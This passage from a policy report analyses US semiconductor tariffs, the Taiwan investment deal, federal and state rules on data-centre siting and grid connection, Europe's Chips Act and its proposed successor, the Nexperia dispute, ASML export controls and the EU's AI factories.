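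On 2 September Lutnick said the administration was working on a "targeted" tariff. According to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026), companies that produce in the United States would be exempt, but those that do not build there should expect to pay. *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*, in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, reports that the government had not announced a broader rate as of 26 November.

Meanwhile, the administration has proposed separate tariffs on 14 economies under Section 301, a law on unfair foreign trade practices. These would largely spare technology. Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t* lists chips, servers and most chipmaking equipment among the exempt goods, although technology from China could face an additional tariff of up to 10 per cent. A final decision on the proposed tariffs is due by 11 March 2027. The exemptions suggest that the White House is reluctant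 to make data centres more expensive, but it could still take a different approach in the second phase of the chip tariff.

The technology industry has lobbied hard to keep the data-centre exemption. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), from a trade association for computer and internet companies, estimates that a 25 per cent tariff on chips and servers would add 15.6 per cent to the cost of building a data centre. It says this would put $900 billion of planned investment at risk between 2027 and 2031, or $180 billion a year. The association's June estimate was half that, and the increase comes mainly from larger construction plans.

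The association is right that a tariff would raise costs, but its estimate of the total is probably too high. Nvidia can sell every advanced chip TSMC makes for it and earns a large profit on each, so it might absorb part of a tariff to keep its American customers. If it did not, more chips would go to data centres in other countries, which would undermine the administration's aim of keeping AI computing power in the United States.

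### The Taiwan agreement

The threat of a second phase of tariffs has been useful in negotiations. On 15 January 2026, the day the narrow tariff took effect, the Commerce Department announced an agreement with Taiwan. Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan is to provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees. In return, Taiwanese chipmakers that build American factories get relief from Section 232 tariffs in proportion to the capacity they plan and complete, according to Foley Hoag's *Trump Administration Adopts A Dual-Track Approach To Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026).

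Under the department's January terms, a company may import up to 2.5 times its planned American capacity without the duty while it builds, and 1.5 times its new capacity once it finishes. A company building a factory for 20,000 wafers a month could therefore import chips from 50,000 wafers a month during construction and from 30,000 afterwards. To keep importing the larger amount without the duty, it would have to start another factory. Taiwan's government says imports above the quota would face a tariff of at most 15 per cent.

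The agreement offers relief from a Section 232 tariff that does not exist yet. That relief still has value to TSMC because the threat is legally credible. The Supreme Court struck down other Trump tariffs in February 2026, but those did not rest on Section 232. In July TSMC added $100 billion to its planned American investment. The tax credit and customers who wanted more chips than TSMC could make encouraged the increase, and the agreement may have too, but nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

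### How much of this has helped AI chips?

Processor manufacturing has benefited most. TSMC's first Arizona factory uses the same generation of technology as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and in October 2025 the two companies showed the first Blackwell wafer made there. By then the United States could make the most complex part of a leading AI chip, which it could not do when Congress passed the CHIPS Act. But most of the output that executives celebrated in December was for other purposes. Apple's chips mainly go into phones and computers, and AMD's are ordinary server processors.

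AI chips made at TSMC's Arizona factory still have to go to Taiwan before they can be put into servers, because TSMC does all its advanced packaging in Asia. A blockade or earthquake in Taiwan would therefore interrupt the supply of AI chips from Arizona as well. TSMC plans two packaging plants at the Arizona site. Amkor in Arizona and SK Hynix in Indiana have CHIPS awards for packaging plants that they planned to open in 2028. The watchdog says the Commerce Department has neglected a national packaging research programme, among others.

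High-bandwidth memory is no further along, since Micron's new American factories have not yet produced any chips. Until American packaging and memory production catch up, more processor factories in Arizona will increase the world's supply of AI chips but will not give the United States an independent supply.

TSMC's Arizona factories reduce dependence on the island of Taiwan, but American chip designers depend on TSMC as much as before. Intel is the only American company that develops and manufactures the most advanced processors at home, but it could reduce that dependence sooner with packaging than with processors. It is TSMC's main competitor in advanced packaging, and the worldwide shortage gives it a chance to win customers who cannot get enough from TSMC.

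## How does the US government shape where data centres are built and who uses them?

Private companies pay for most American data centres. They were already building about as fast as they could get chips and electricity, so the federal government has had little reason to subsidise data centres as it does chip factories. It has instead offered federal land, promised faster permits, pressed grid operators to connect large users sooner and supplied some computing power to researchers. The most advanced project on federal land broke ground in March 2026 and should start operating in 2028. States and local governments control much of what a data centre needs, and some have begun refusing to provide it.

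### What the companies spend

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $207 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. At that rate, they spend $39 billion, the size of the CHIPS Act's manufacturing fund, every 17 days. Their total for the year could reach $740 billion.

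The table combines nine-month figures from a Turkish article, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), with full-year forecasts from LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

| Company | January to September 2026 | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $175.7 billion | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $132 billion | About $200 billion |
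| Microsoft | $106 billion | $175 billion |
| Meta | $83.1 billion | About $150 billion |

These totals are worldwide and include things like Amazon's warehouses, so spending on American data centres is lower. However, Amazon's chief executive said most of the company's investment would go towards AI, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*.

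The companies can no longer easily pay for all this from their earnings. In the first nine months of 2026, the four together took in $498 billion from their operations and invested $496.7 billion. They and Oracle also sold $218 billion of bonds. If lenders become more cautious, federal loans could matter more. The largest so far have gone to electricity suppliers. In February 2026, the Energy Department lent $26.5 billion to two utilities in Georgia and Alabama, which plan to add more than 16 gigawatts of power, according to the department's *Powering America's AI Future*.

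### Two presidents' plans for federal land

Six days before leaving office, Biden signed the executive order *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). It required the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three sites that they could lease to private companies for "frontier" data centres, those able to train models about as good as the best available. The companies would have to pay for everything and match their electricity demand with new clean power, which could include nuclear plants or gas plants that captured at least 90 per cent of their carbon dioxide. Biden wanted the data centres running by the end of 2027.

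Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 but kept the idea of leasing federal land. *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), which replaced it, has no clean-power condition and includes gas turbines and coal equipment in what it supports. A project qualifies if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power or if its sponsor commits at least $500 million. Officials can also designate smaller projects. The January 2026 chip tariff exempts large data centres using a similar 100-megawatt threshold.

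The July order tries to save time in several ways:

- Agencies look for types of work that they can exempt from detailed environmental review.
- Federal funding of less than half a project's cost normally does not trigger such a review.
- A federal council can publish a project's permit timetable online, which makes delays visible.
- Wildlife agencies assess common construction work for ten years at once.

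It is hard to tell how much time this has saved. Federal environmental reviews apply to federal decisions, and a data centre on private land may need few of those. The order also leaves state and local requirements in place.

In April 2025 the Energy Department asked for proposals for data centres on 16 of its federal sites, according to Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky*. The department chose four of the sites in July and later added Portsmouth, which is now ahead of the others.

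| Energy Department site | Developer | Planned size | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy, owned mostly by Japan's SoftBank | 10 GW data centre | Groundbreaking in March 2026, first phase due in 2028 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield | 1.8 GW data centre | Developer chosen in July 2026 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 2 GW of on-site power | Lease talks announced in July 2026 |
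| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | | | Call for proposals in September 2025 |
| Idaho National Laboratory | | | Call for proposals in September 2025 |

The entries for Savannah River, Oak Ridge and Idaho come from World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) and Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025). Even Portsmouth will miss Biden's deadline, and gas will supply most of its power.

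Portsmouth also shows that a federal landlord may have little say over who uses the computers. The Department of Energy (2026) suggested the campus could support research on fusion and quantum computing, but OpenAI has since taken a 20-year lease. Nvidia agreed to cover part of the loss if OpenAI leaves and SB Energy can't find another tenant or sell the site for enough. That guarantee could reach $105 billion for the first phase, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*. In return, Nvidia gets to supply all the chips for the first half of the site. The government had some influence, since the commerce and energy secretaries were closely involved in the project, but the announced terms don't reserve any capacity for public use.

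### Paducah, from offer to power connection

Paducah is a former uranium enrichment plant that closed in 2013. It already has heavy transmission lines, water treatment and fibre connections, which is much of its appeal. POWER's *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site* gives most of the dates:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Energy Department selects the site |
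| 4 November 2025 | It invites offers from developers |
| 30 January 2026 | Offers are due |
| 29 July 2026 | It announces Brookfield for the data centre and NextEra for the power plant |
| Still to come in July 2026 | Final contracts, and state approval of the power agreement |
| 2031 or 2032 | Completion |

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) gives 2031 for the end of construction, while the developers expect to reach full capacity in 2032.

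The campus will be able to draw 1,800 megawatts, enough for about 900,000 current AI chips at roughly 200 megawatts per 100,000 chips. About 1,200 megawatts of the total will run the computers. Brookfield puts the cost at $100 billion and expects to spend 70 per cent of it on servers, chips and other equipment.

The developers advertise 4,600 megawatts of "generation", but 2,600 of those are batteries, which only store electricity. The gas plant can produce 2,000 megawatts, 200 more than the campus might use. That leaves a fairly small surplus for the neighbours, and none when a large turbine is out of service. The department had particularly invited proposals for small nuclear reactors, but the winning bid includes none.

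The campus has free federal land, but it still needs power. A local cooperative will supply electricity that it buys from a larger one, and the Kentucky Public Service Commission has to approve their agreement. The commission can decide how the cooperatives divide costs between the campus and their other customers.

### The queue for the grid

Connecting a data centre to the grid usually requires a study of whether existing lines can carry the electricity it needs, and then a wait for any new lines to be built. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states, while states regulate local electricity service. Large data centres complicate this division because a single one can now affect the grid across several states.

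In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to consider national rules for connecting users of more than 20 megawatts. FERC began with the largest regional grid operator, PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. In December it ordered PJM to offer new services to data centres built beside power plants. Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM To Facilitate Faster Integration Of Large Electric Loads* describes three:

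- Under interim service, a data centre takes whatever power the grid can spare until new lines are ready.
- Under a firm contract, it can always draw up to an agreed amount but never more.
- Under a non-firm contract, it also agrees a limit, but the grid does not guarantee the supply.

A 500-megawatt data centre next to a 400-megawatt power plant could sign a firm contract for 100 megawatts and pay for grid service on 100 instead of 500. If the plant failed, the data centre would have to cut its use by four-fifths or run its own backup. A company that trains models may find this easier to accept than one that answers customers' questions all day.

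On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to show that their rules for large users were adequate or propose better ones (National Law Review, *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation*, 2026). The order did less than the administration wanted (Sorg and Paullin, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, 2026). Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find them (Howland, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*, 2026).

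In October, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to cut power to large users that did not bring enough new generation with them, partly because the plan intruded on the states' powers (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM now has to find another way to protect other users in a shortage.

These rules matter a lot to Portsmouth. SB Energy has promised to pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission, and its plans include roughly 10.2 gigawatts of gas plants. But in mid-October, almost seven months after the groundbreaking, PJM was still telling regulators how it planned to study the project (Howland, 2026, *PJM plans to study SoftBank's Ohio AI project under state agreement approach*).

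### Computing power for researchers

The National AI Research Resource is one of two federal programmes that try to decide who uses AI chips. The National Science Foundation launched it as a pilot in January 2024. It gives academic researchers time on existing public supercomputers and credits that cloud companies have donated. Because it shares out computing capacity that others own, it has no chip count comparable to that of a single data centre.

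The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is more ambitious. It directs the Energy Department to connect its laboratories' supercomputers with scientific data and AI models, and to use them to speed up research in fields such as energy and materials. A month before the order, the department announced Solstice, a supercomputer planned for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

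If those chips match the B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, Solstice would equal about 230,000 H100s. Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's largest site imply that SpaceX's Colossus 2 has the equivalent of around 1.2 million H100s, about five times as much computing power as Solstice, the government's largest planned AI machine for science. Solstice would greatly help researchers who now wait for time on much smaller systems, but it would not let the government train models on the scale of the leading companies.

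### Electricity bills, water and jobs

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that data centres could use 11.8 per cent of US electricity by 2030, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3 per cent. Many people expect this demand to raise their electricity bills. Whether it does depends on how much each new data centre adds to the grid's costs and how much of that addition it pays.

A new data centre can lower or raise other customers' network costs, depending on the cost of any new power lines it needs. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on its network and its customers use 1,000 megawatts, so each megawatt costs them $100,000 a year. If a data centre doubles demand without needing new lines, the cost falls to $50,000. If it needs new lines that add $150 million a year, and all customers pay the same rate per megawatt, the cost rises to $125,000.

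A data centre could help keep electricity bills down in eastern Kentucky, where coal mines and a steel mill have closed, leaving fewer customers to pay for the network. WKYU's *In Eastern Kentucky, data centers hold worry, promise* (2026) describes a food pantry whose monthly bill rose from at most $900 to $2,000, and a local utility that sees a planned one-gigawatt data centre as part of the solution. The developer, TeraWulf, has offered to pay for new power lines and a power plant.

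A utility risks building for a data centre that then closes early or uses less power than expected. The administration's answer is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which companies promise to supply or buy the power they need and pay for grid upgrades. Seven large technology companies signed it on 4 March 2026, and by late July it had more than 200 signatories. The pledge is voluntary, although the Energy Department says it "requires" companies to do this.

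Legislation would be firmer, but perhaps only slightly. On 21 July a House committee voted 52–0 for a bill that would require state regulators to consider charging data centres of 100 megawatts or more the full cost of upgrades and asking them for financial guarantees. Regulators would not have to do either. Kentucky's governor, Andy Beshear, went further in August with an order that bars the state's regulator from passing data-centre costs on to households. Nobody has yet tested the order in court.

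Water and land cause separate disputes. The Energy Department funds research into more efficient cooling and water reuse, which may help future data centres more than those now under construction. A local group has raised questions about the project at Paducah, where the department is still treating a large plume of contaminated groundwater. The department expects the whole clean-up to last until 2065, according to WTOP's *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026). In Ohio, the new transmission lines will also affect landowners who live far from the site.

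Supporters of data centres usually point to jobs and tax revenue, and the argument from tax revenue is stronger. The Paducah project should create about 8,000 construction jobs but only 600 permanent ones, or one permanent job for every $167 million invested. Loudoun County in Virginia collected more than $875 million in tax from data centres in a single year. Local governments that grant large tax exemptions give up much of that benefit.

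These arguments do not seem to have persuaded most people. Only a third of Americans approve of the pace of construction, according to a poll in Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026), and most would oppose a data centre in their own community.

### New York's moratorium

On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to halt new large data centres. Her order pauses state environmental permits for data centres that use 50 megawatts or more while officials study the effects on electricity, water, air and noise and write common standards. Applications that were already complete can go ahead.

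Hochul's office expects the pause to last up to a year, but Mondaq's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) points out that the order sets no such limit. The state legislature had already passed a stricter bill covering data centres above 20 megawatts. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in the spring, but the governor vetoed it.

Most restrictions on building data centres are local. By July more than 100 municipalities had adopted or considered a moratorium. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) counts 14 state legislatures with bills to restrict construction.

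Trump said New York's order would harm the economy. The data-centre operator Digital Realty predicted that investment would move to other states, which is probably right, because companies that cannot get permits in New York can build elsewhere. In May, large users, including data centres, were waiting to connect more than 12 gigawatts of demand to the state's grid. Losing some of that investment may be acceptable to New York. Nationally, a moratorium in one state mostly changes where companies build, unless many other states follow.

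### Who can block a project?

A data centre needs several approvals, and a refusal of any one of them can stop it.

| What the project needs | Who can usually refuse | What Washington can do |
|---|---|---|
| Private land | City or county, through zoning | Little without a new law |
| Federal land | The agency that manages it | Grant or refuse a lease |
| State environmental permits | State agencies | Change the federal standards that some of them apply |
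| Electricity from a local utility | State utility commission | Offer loans or apply political pressure |
| Use of the interstate grid | Regional grid operator | FERC can order it to change its rules |

A president's wish to build data centres faster does not override a state's permit or zoning laws. Trump's July 2025 order applies only as far as existing law allows. Congress could probably override some state restrictions by passing a law, but the main bill on electricity costs leaves the decision to state regulators.

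Federal land gives the administration more control because it can choose the site and the developer. Even there, Kentucky's regulator could delay the Paducah project by rejecting the power agreement. A developer might avoid this by generating all its electricity off-grid, but it would still need permits for the power plant and would have no grid backup.

A data centre can also need local approval, even when the state supports it. Coen (2026), in *New York Enacting Nation’s First Statewide Data Center Moratorium*, notes that projects in New York will still need this approval after the state lifts its moratorium. A town could then refuse a data centre that both the governor and the president wanted.

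## Why did Europe's first chip programme miss its target, and what would the second change?

The EU's Chips Act, adopted in 2023, set a target for Europe to make a fifth of the world's chips, by value, by 2030. The Commission now forecasts 11.7 per cent. The Commission controlled only about a tenth of the public money, the target had little to do with the chips that European industry was short of, and Intel abandoned the largest planned factory. In June 2026 the Commission proposed a replacement, Chips Act 2.0, which would do more to find buyers for European chips but has little secure funding so far.

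### Whose money was it?

During the pandemic, German car production fell to the level of 1975 because carmakers could not get enough chips. The Commission proposed the Chips Act in response in February 2022, and it took effect in September 2023. It has three parts, or "pillars":

- Research: the EU and member states pay for shared facilities, including pilot lines (small production lines for testing new processes), an online design platform and a fund for start-ups.
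- Factories: member states may subsidise a chip factory if it is the "first of a kind" in the EU, meaning that its product or process is new there. EU law restricts most subsidies to companies, so factories need this permission.
- Crises: the Commission and member states watch for shortages. In a declared crisis, the Commission can demand information from companies, buy chips on behalf of several countries and order some factories to serve critical customers first.

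The Commission announced at least €43 billion for the programme and expected companies to invest a similar amount. The breakdown below comes from *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025), an audit by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's spending watchdog.

| Expected source | € billion |
|---|---|
| EU money managed by the Commission or its chip partnership with member states and industry | 4.5 |
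| Other EU money | 1.4 |
| Member states | 35.3 |
| Investment that the start-up fund would attract | 2.1 |
| Total | 43.3 |

Member states were therefore supposed to provide about four-fifths of the money, mostly as subsidies for factories. The Commission had to approve those subsidies but had no power to coordinate them. It also could not offer a tax credit like the American one, because member states decide on tax incentives.

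### What the 20 per cent target measured

The target was for "cutting-edge and sustainable" chips, and the Commission defined cutting-edge as below 5 nanometres. But its starting figure of 10 per cent for 2020 was based on the revenue of EU-based companies along the whole supply chain. Only one company in Taiwan and one in South Korea made 5-nanometre chips that year, so Europe's starting share of cutting-edge chips was zero.

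The measure still has odd results. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the text of Chips Act 2.0, includes sales of machines and materials in Europe's share of "chips" but counts only companies with headquarters in the EU. An ASML machine sold to Taiwan therefore raises the share, while an American company's factory in Germany would not.

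The figures for recent years come from *Le Chips Act 2.0 veut relancer une ambition européenne*, an article in the French business magazine Alliancy, and from EUbusiness.

| Year | EU share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8.9% | Alliancy |
| 2022 | 9.8% | EUbusiness |
| 2025 | 10.5% | Alliancy |
| 2030 (forecast) | 11.7% | European Court of Auditors |

On these figures, Europe gained 1.6 percentage points in four years and would need to gain another 9.5 in the next five, almost five times the pace. Even the first gain is uncertain, because Alliancy gives no source for its 10.5 per cent and the Commission still puts the share below 10 per cent.

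The 11.7 per cent figure is a forecast that the Commission published in July 2024 and the auditors later cited. heise online's *European chip production* points out that the forecast predates Intel's decision to put its German factories on indefinite hold, and that the share could even fall. If the forecast only counts EU-based companies, though, losing Intel's factories would hurt European production without changing the official share much.

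### Why the programme fell short

The programme involved too little investment to meet its target. The European Court of Auditors cites a 2022 ASML estimate that reaching a 20 per cent share would require €251 billion of investment by 2030, and that keeping the existing 8 per cent would require €63 billion. The Act's €86 billion of public and private investment is about a third of what the 20 per cent share would require. The world's top chipmakers had budgeted €405 billion for 2020 to 2023 alone.

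It was also too late. A chip factory takes four to five years to build, so one approved in 2025 may not start production until 2030. Approvals were slow even for small projects. The Italian chip company Ephos waited two years for a grant of €41.5 million, according to InfoCom's *Η Ε.Ε. ετοιμάζει νέο πλαίσιο για τη βιομηχανία των chips* (2026).

Intel's withdrawal did the most damage. Germany had promised the company €9.9 billion towards two factories in Magdeburg that would have cost over €30 billion. This subsidy was nearly half of the €21.9 billion that the Commission expected member states to spend on first-of-a-kind factories. Intel was losing money and had few outside customers for its foundry business. It paused the project in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025, along with a packaging plant in Poland. The auditors had counted 13 existing or possible first-of-a-kind projects.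 Only two would have made cutting-edge chips, and Intel had already put both on hold. InfoCom adds that Germany later cut €3 billion from its chip funding and moved some of the money to roads and bridges.

A larger subsidy might have kept Intel in Magdeburg longer, but it would not have created demand for the chips. The Commission came to a similar conclusion about Europe in general in its evaluation of the first Act. Demand is spread across many industries that each buy small volumes, so a new factory might not get enough orders.

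I find the auditors' criticism of the target itself the most serious, because it applies even to a well-funded programme.

The pandemic shortages mostly involved older chips, and European companies surveyed by the Commission in 2022 expected most of their demand to be for chips of 65 to 90 nanometres. A factory for 3-nanometre processors would not have helped a carmaker waiting for a simple controller. The Commission might have noticed this in a full impact assessment, but it skipped one because of the urgency. It also never fully evaluated its previous chip strategy, from 2013. European chipmaking capacity grew by 63 per cent between 2012 and 2022, but Europe's share fell because other regions grew faster.

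### What companies did build

By the time of the audit, the Commission had approved €10.2 billion in subsidies for four first-of-a-kind factories, alongside €21 billion of private money. The largest, in Dresden, will cost more than €10 billion, half of it from the German government. TSMC is building it with three European chipmakers, Bosch, Infineon and NXP, and they plan to start production in 2027 on processes of 12 to 28 nanometres. In Sicily, STMicroelectronics is building a plant for silicon carbide chips, which control electric power in cars and industrial equipment.

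These factories are useful to European industry, but none will make advanced AI processors. The European Commission now counts €52 billion of public and private investment in factories that are going ahead. A year earlier, it had credited the Act with over €80 billion, according to *A Reality Check from the EU Court of Auditors*, a response by Masucci, Intel's head of EU affairs. The older figure probably included plans that did not go ahead, such as Intel's.

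The research pillar has done better. It has set up five pilot lines, a network of competence centres and an early version of the design platform. However, the Commission's evaluation found that few of the technologies have moved from the laboratory to mass production. It also found that the part of the start-up fund that makes direct grants and investments ran out of money within two years.

### The Nexperia affair

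Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes very simple chips that often cost a few cents each. Almost every car contains hundreds of them. Nexperia produces many of its wafers in Hamburg but sends most of those to Dongguan in China, where workers cut them up and package the chips.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law to take powers over Nexperia's major decisions, fearing that the company's Chinese chief executive would move technology and production out of Europe. A week later, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive. By then, China had blocked exports from Nexperia's Dongguan plant.

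Carmakers soon ran short of chips. Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico, and Agence Europe's *EU wants to secure its place in global market* reports that some European companies suspended production because they had no other supplier. China began allowing exports again in November, after its trade truce with the United States, and the Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November. But the company remained divided. Its Dutch management had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, and in February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered an investigation and kept the chief executive suspended.

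The US government was also involved. Wingtech was already on the US Entity List, and on the day of the Dutch order BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which would have extended the restrictions to Nexperia. Dutch court documents show that American officials had said in June that the chief executive would probably have to leave for Nexperia to get an exemption. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

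The affair is a good argument against judging Europe's security by its share of cutting-edge chips. Europe had the factory in Hamburg but could not get the finished chips, because they were packaged in China.

### What Chips Act 2.0 would change

The biggest change is the attention to buyers. A "demand forum" would bring together chipmakers and customers in industries such as cars, defence and cloud computing, so that customers could say what they need before anyone builds a factory. The Commission would also help public bodies in different countries buy advanced systems jointly. The proposal's recitals describe a forum for matchmaking that does not commit anyone to a purchase. Such a forum would do little to solve Intel's problem in Magdeburg, since a bank or investor would want to see signed orders.

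Public tenders could have more effect. Authorities that buy critical infrastructure could ask bidders to declare where their chips come from, how many suppliers they have and whether they have a "domestic" alternative. They could then make security of supply a condition of the contract or a reason to prefer one bid. This would be voluntary at first, but the Commission could make the declarations compulsory for particular authorities and products if it found that the voluntary approach was not working.

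The proposal allows exceptions for high costs or a lack of alternatives, and Alliancy expects buyers to use them often because the EU imports 78 per cent of its chips. "Domestic" also includes companies from countries whose trade agreements with the EU guarantee access to public contracts. The United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan belong to the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, so an American chip made in Taiwan could often count as domestic. China does not belong, so the rule would do much more to reduce dependence on China than on the United States or Taiwan. However, the EU could withdraw domestic status from a country that broke trade rules.

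The Commission could also name "strategic projects" that involve more than one member state. National authorities would have to decide on their permits within 12 months of a complete application, through a single procedure. The European Commission estimates that design and permits take 7.5 months longer in the EU than in competing countries and that each year of delay adds 5 per cent to a project's cost. For a factory costing €20 billion, that gives:

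€20 billion × 5% × (7.5 ÷ 12) = €625 million

That saving is worthwhile, but it is only about 3 per cent of the cost, much less than a typical subsidy. In return for their status, strategic projects would have to accept priority orders in a crisis.

Under the first Act, the Commission can compel companies to provide information only once the Council, which represents the member states, has declared a crisis. The new proposal would let it send requests after an early warning, though one passage in the Commission's explanatory memorandum still limits them to a declared crisis. Companies could avoid direct requests at the early-warning stage by joining a new platform that pools supply-chain data and shows each member only its own data and anonymous totals. Such powers might have revealed the dependence on Dongguan sooner, but they would not have increased the supply of chips. The proposal's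 wider definition of first-of-a-kind projects, which would clearly include packaging and circuit boards, is probably the more useful response to Nexperia.

The main plan for AI is a factory that would combine leading-edge manufacturing with advanced packaging, which no EU site does now. It would be open to different chip designers, and the Commission hopes that new European data centres, including the AI gigafactories, will create demand for its chips. Income Magazine's *UE estimează că are nevoie de 120 de miliarde de euro*, which relays a Bloomberg report on drafts of the plan, puts the cost at €30 billion and the process at 3 nanometres.

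Pilot production could start between 2030 and 2033. TSMC began mass production at 3 nanometres in late 2022, so the European factory would start with technology eight to eleven years old unless the plan changes. It could still make useful chips for inference or for the armed forces, but Europe would still depend on Taiwan for the best AI chips. The factory would also need a partner, because no European company has a leading-edge manufacturing process, but the proposal limits strategic projects mainly to entities established in the EU, with exceptions for others in justified cases.

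### How much money is there?

The drafts seen by Bloomberg put the public and private investment needed by 2035 at €120 billion. Very little of that money is certain. Income Magazine reports that the EU will use existing research and digital grants until 2028, and that later funding depends on the next EU budget, which is still under negotiation. The Commission's memorandum gives a figure for only one operating cost, about €70 million for the data platform. Brans (2026), in *Chips Act 2.0 Puts Demand at Center of Europe’s Semiconductor Strategy*, notes that the proposal leaves the largest funding questions to the budget talks.

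The Commission's review board rejected the first version of the impact assessment in January 2026, partly because it left unclear how much independence the EU wanted for each type of chip. The board accepted a revised version in March but still thought the Commission had not properly analysed the risk of inefficient spending. European Parliament Research's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026) adds that the assessment has no operational objectives. The first Act had operational objectives but no measurable targets for any of its three pillars. Without clearer goals, it may again be hard to tell whether the programme is working.

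Companies that answered the Commission's consultation mostly wanted lower costs and easier financing. Chip designers complained about a shortage of venture capital, and manufacturers about slow permits and high energy prices. The proposal deals with permits more convincingly than with energy.

Ministers from all 27 member states called for a stronger Chips Act in September 2025, but their declaration did not commit them to pay for one, and Germany's cut shows how easily a government can redirect money meant for chips. In late November 2026 the proposal was with the European Parliament's industry committee. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text, and there is no date for it to take effect.

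### Can Europe use ASML as a lever?

Europe is much stronger in chipmaking machines than in chips, thanks to ASML's monopoly on EUV machines. EU research programmes helped develop some of this technology, but the European Court of Auditors found that, for two projects it examined, chipmakers use the resulting equipment mainly outside the EU.

The Dutch government, not the Commission, decides on export licences. EUV machines are on the EU's list of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, so ASML needs a licence to sell them outside the EU. EU law also lets a member state control unlisted goods on public security grounds, and the Netherlands did this in September 2023 for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. These use longer-wavelength light, but a chipmaker can still make fairly advanced chips with them by printing a layer in several steps, as SMIC does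 for Huawei. The government considers applications case by case.

American pressure has shaped most of these decisions. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government let a licence lapse in 2019 after lobbying by the first Trump administration. The Dutch controls on DUV machines followed talks with Washington about the US rules of October 2022. In October 2023 the United States applied its export law directly to two older DUV models, and in September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of those machines. Washington can do this partly because ASML's machines contain American technology, including light sources made in San Diego. The Dutch government still makes the formal decision, but it would find it difficult to license a sale to China that the United States strongly opposed. A European company bears the cost, since China provided about a third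 of ASML's machine sales in 2025.

In theory, Europe could use the same control for its own purposes, for example if Washington cut off cloud services or AI chips. An EU law in force since December 2023 allows restrictions on exports to a country that uses trade to coerce the EU or a member state. Member states would first have to agree, by a qualified majority, that the country had done so.

The threat would be hard to carry out. ASML's main EUV customers are TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and Intel, which also make the chips Europe needs. Machines already in their factories would keep running for some time, so a ban would mostly limit new capacity. The United States, meanwhile, could quickly stop supplying the parts ASML needs. Refusing to maintain installed machines would hurt chipmakers sooner, but it would also reduce Europe's supply of AI chips.

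ASML is therefore more useful to Europe as a deterrent than as a weapon. An American government that considers cutting Europe off has to allow for the damage Europe could do in return, even if retaliating would also do Europe great harm. The deterrent works only if other governments believe the EU would act together, and at present the licences are controlled by one member state that has usually followed Washington.

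## How is Europe trying to add computing capacity?

The EU probably has less than 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and it has two programmes for adding more. The older one has created 19 "AI factories" around public supercomputers. Under the newer one, private consortia would build up to seven much larger "AI gigafactories", and public bodies would commit in advance to buying some of the computing time. If all seven were built at the minimum required size, together they would have at most about half the computing power of the largest American site today.

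None of the seven is under construction. The tender opened on 30 July 2026 and was due to close on 12 November, but it has been extended three times and is still open. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) would make data centres easier to build across the EU but would provide little new funding.

### The 19 AI factories

The EU and participating states buy supercomputers together through EuroHPC, a joint undertaking. EuroHPC's slides put the investment at €2.6 billion for 19 AI factories in 16 countries, an average of at most about €140 million per factory. Thirteen "antennas" connect users elsewhere to one of the factories.

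AI factories mainly serve start-ups, smaller companies and researchers. ActuIA's *EuroHPC selects six new sites including one in France* explains that users get training and technical help as well as time on the computers. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen said in November that some factories were running and others were still under construction, according to DN's *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*.

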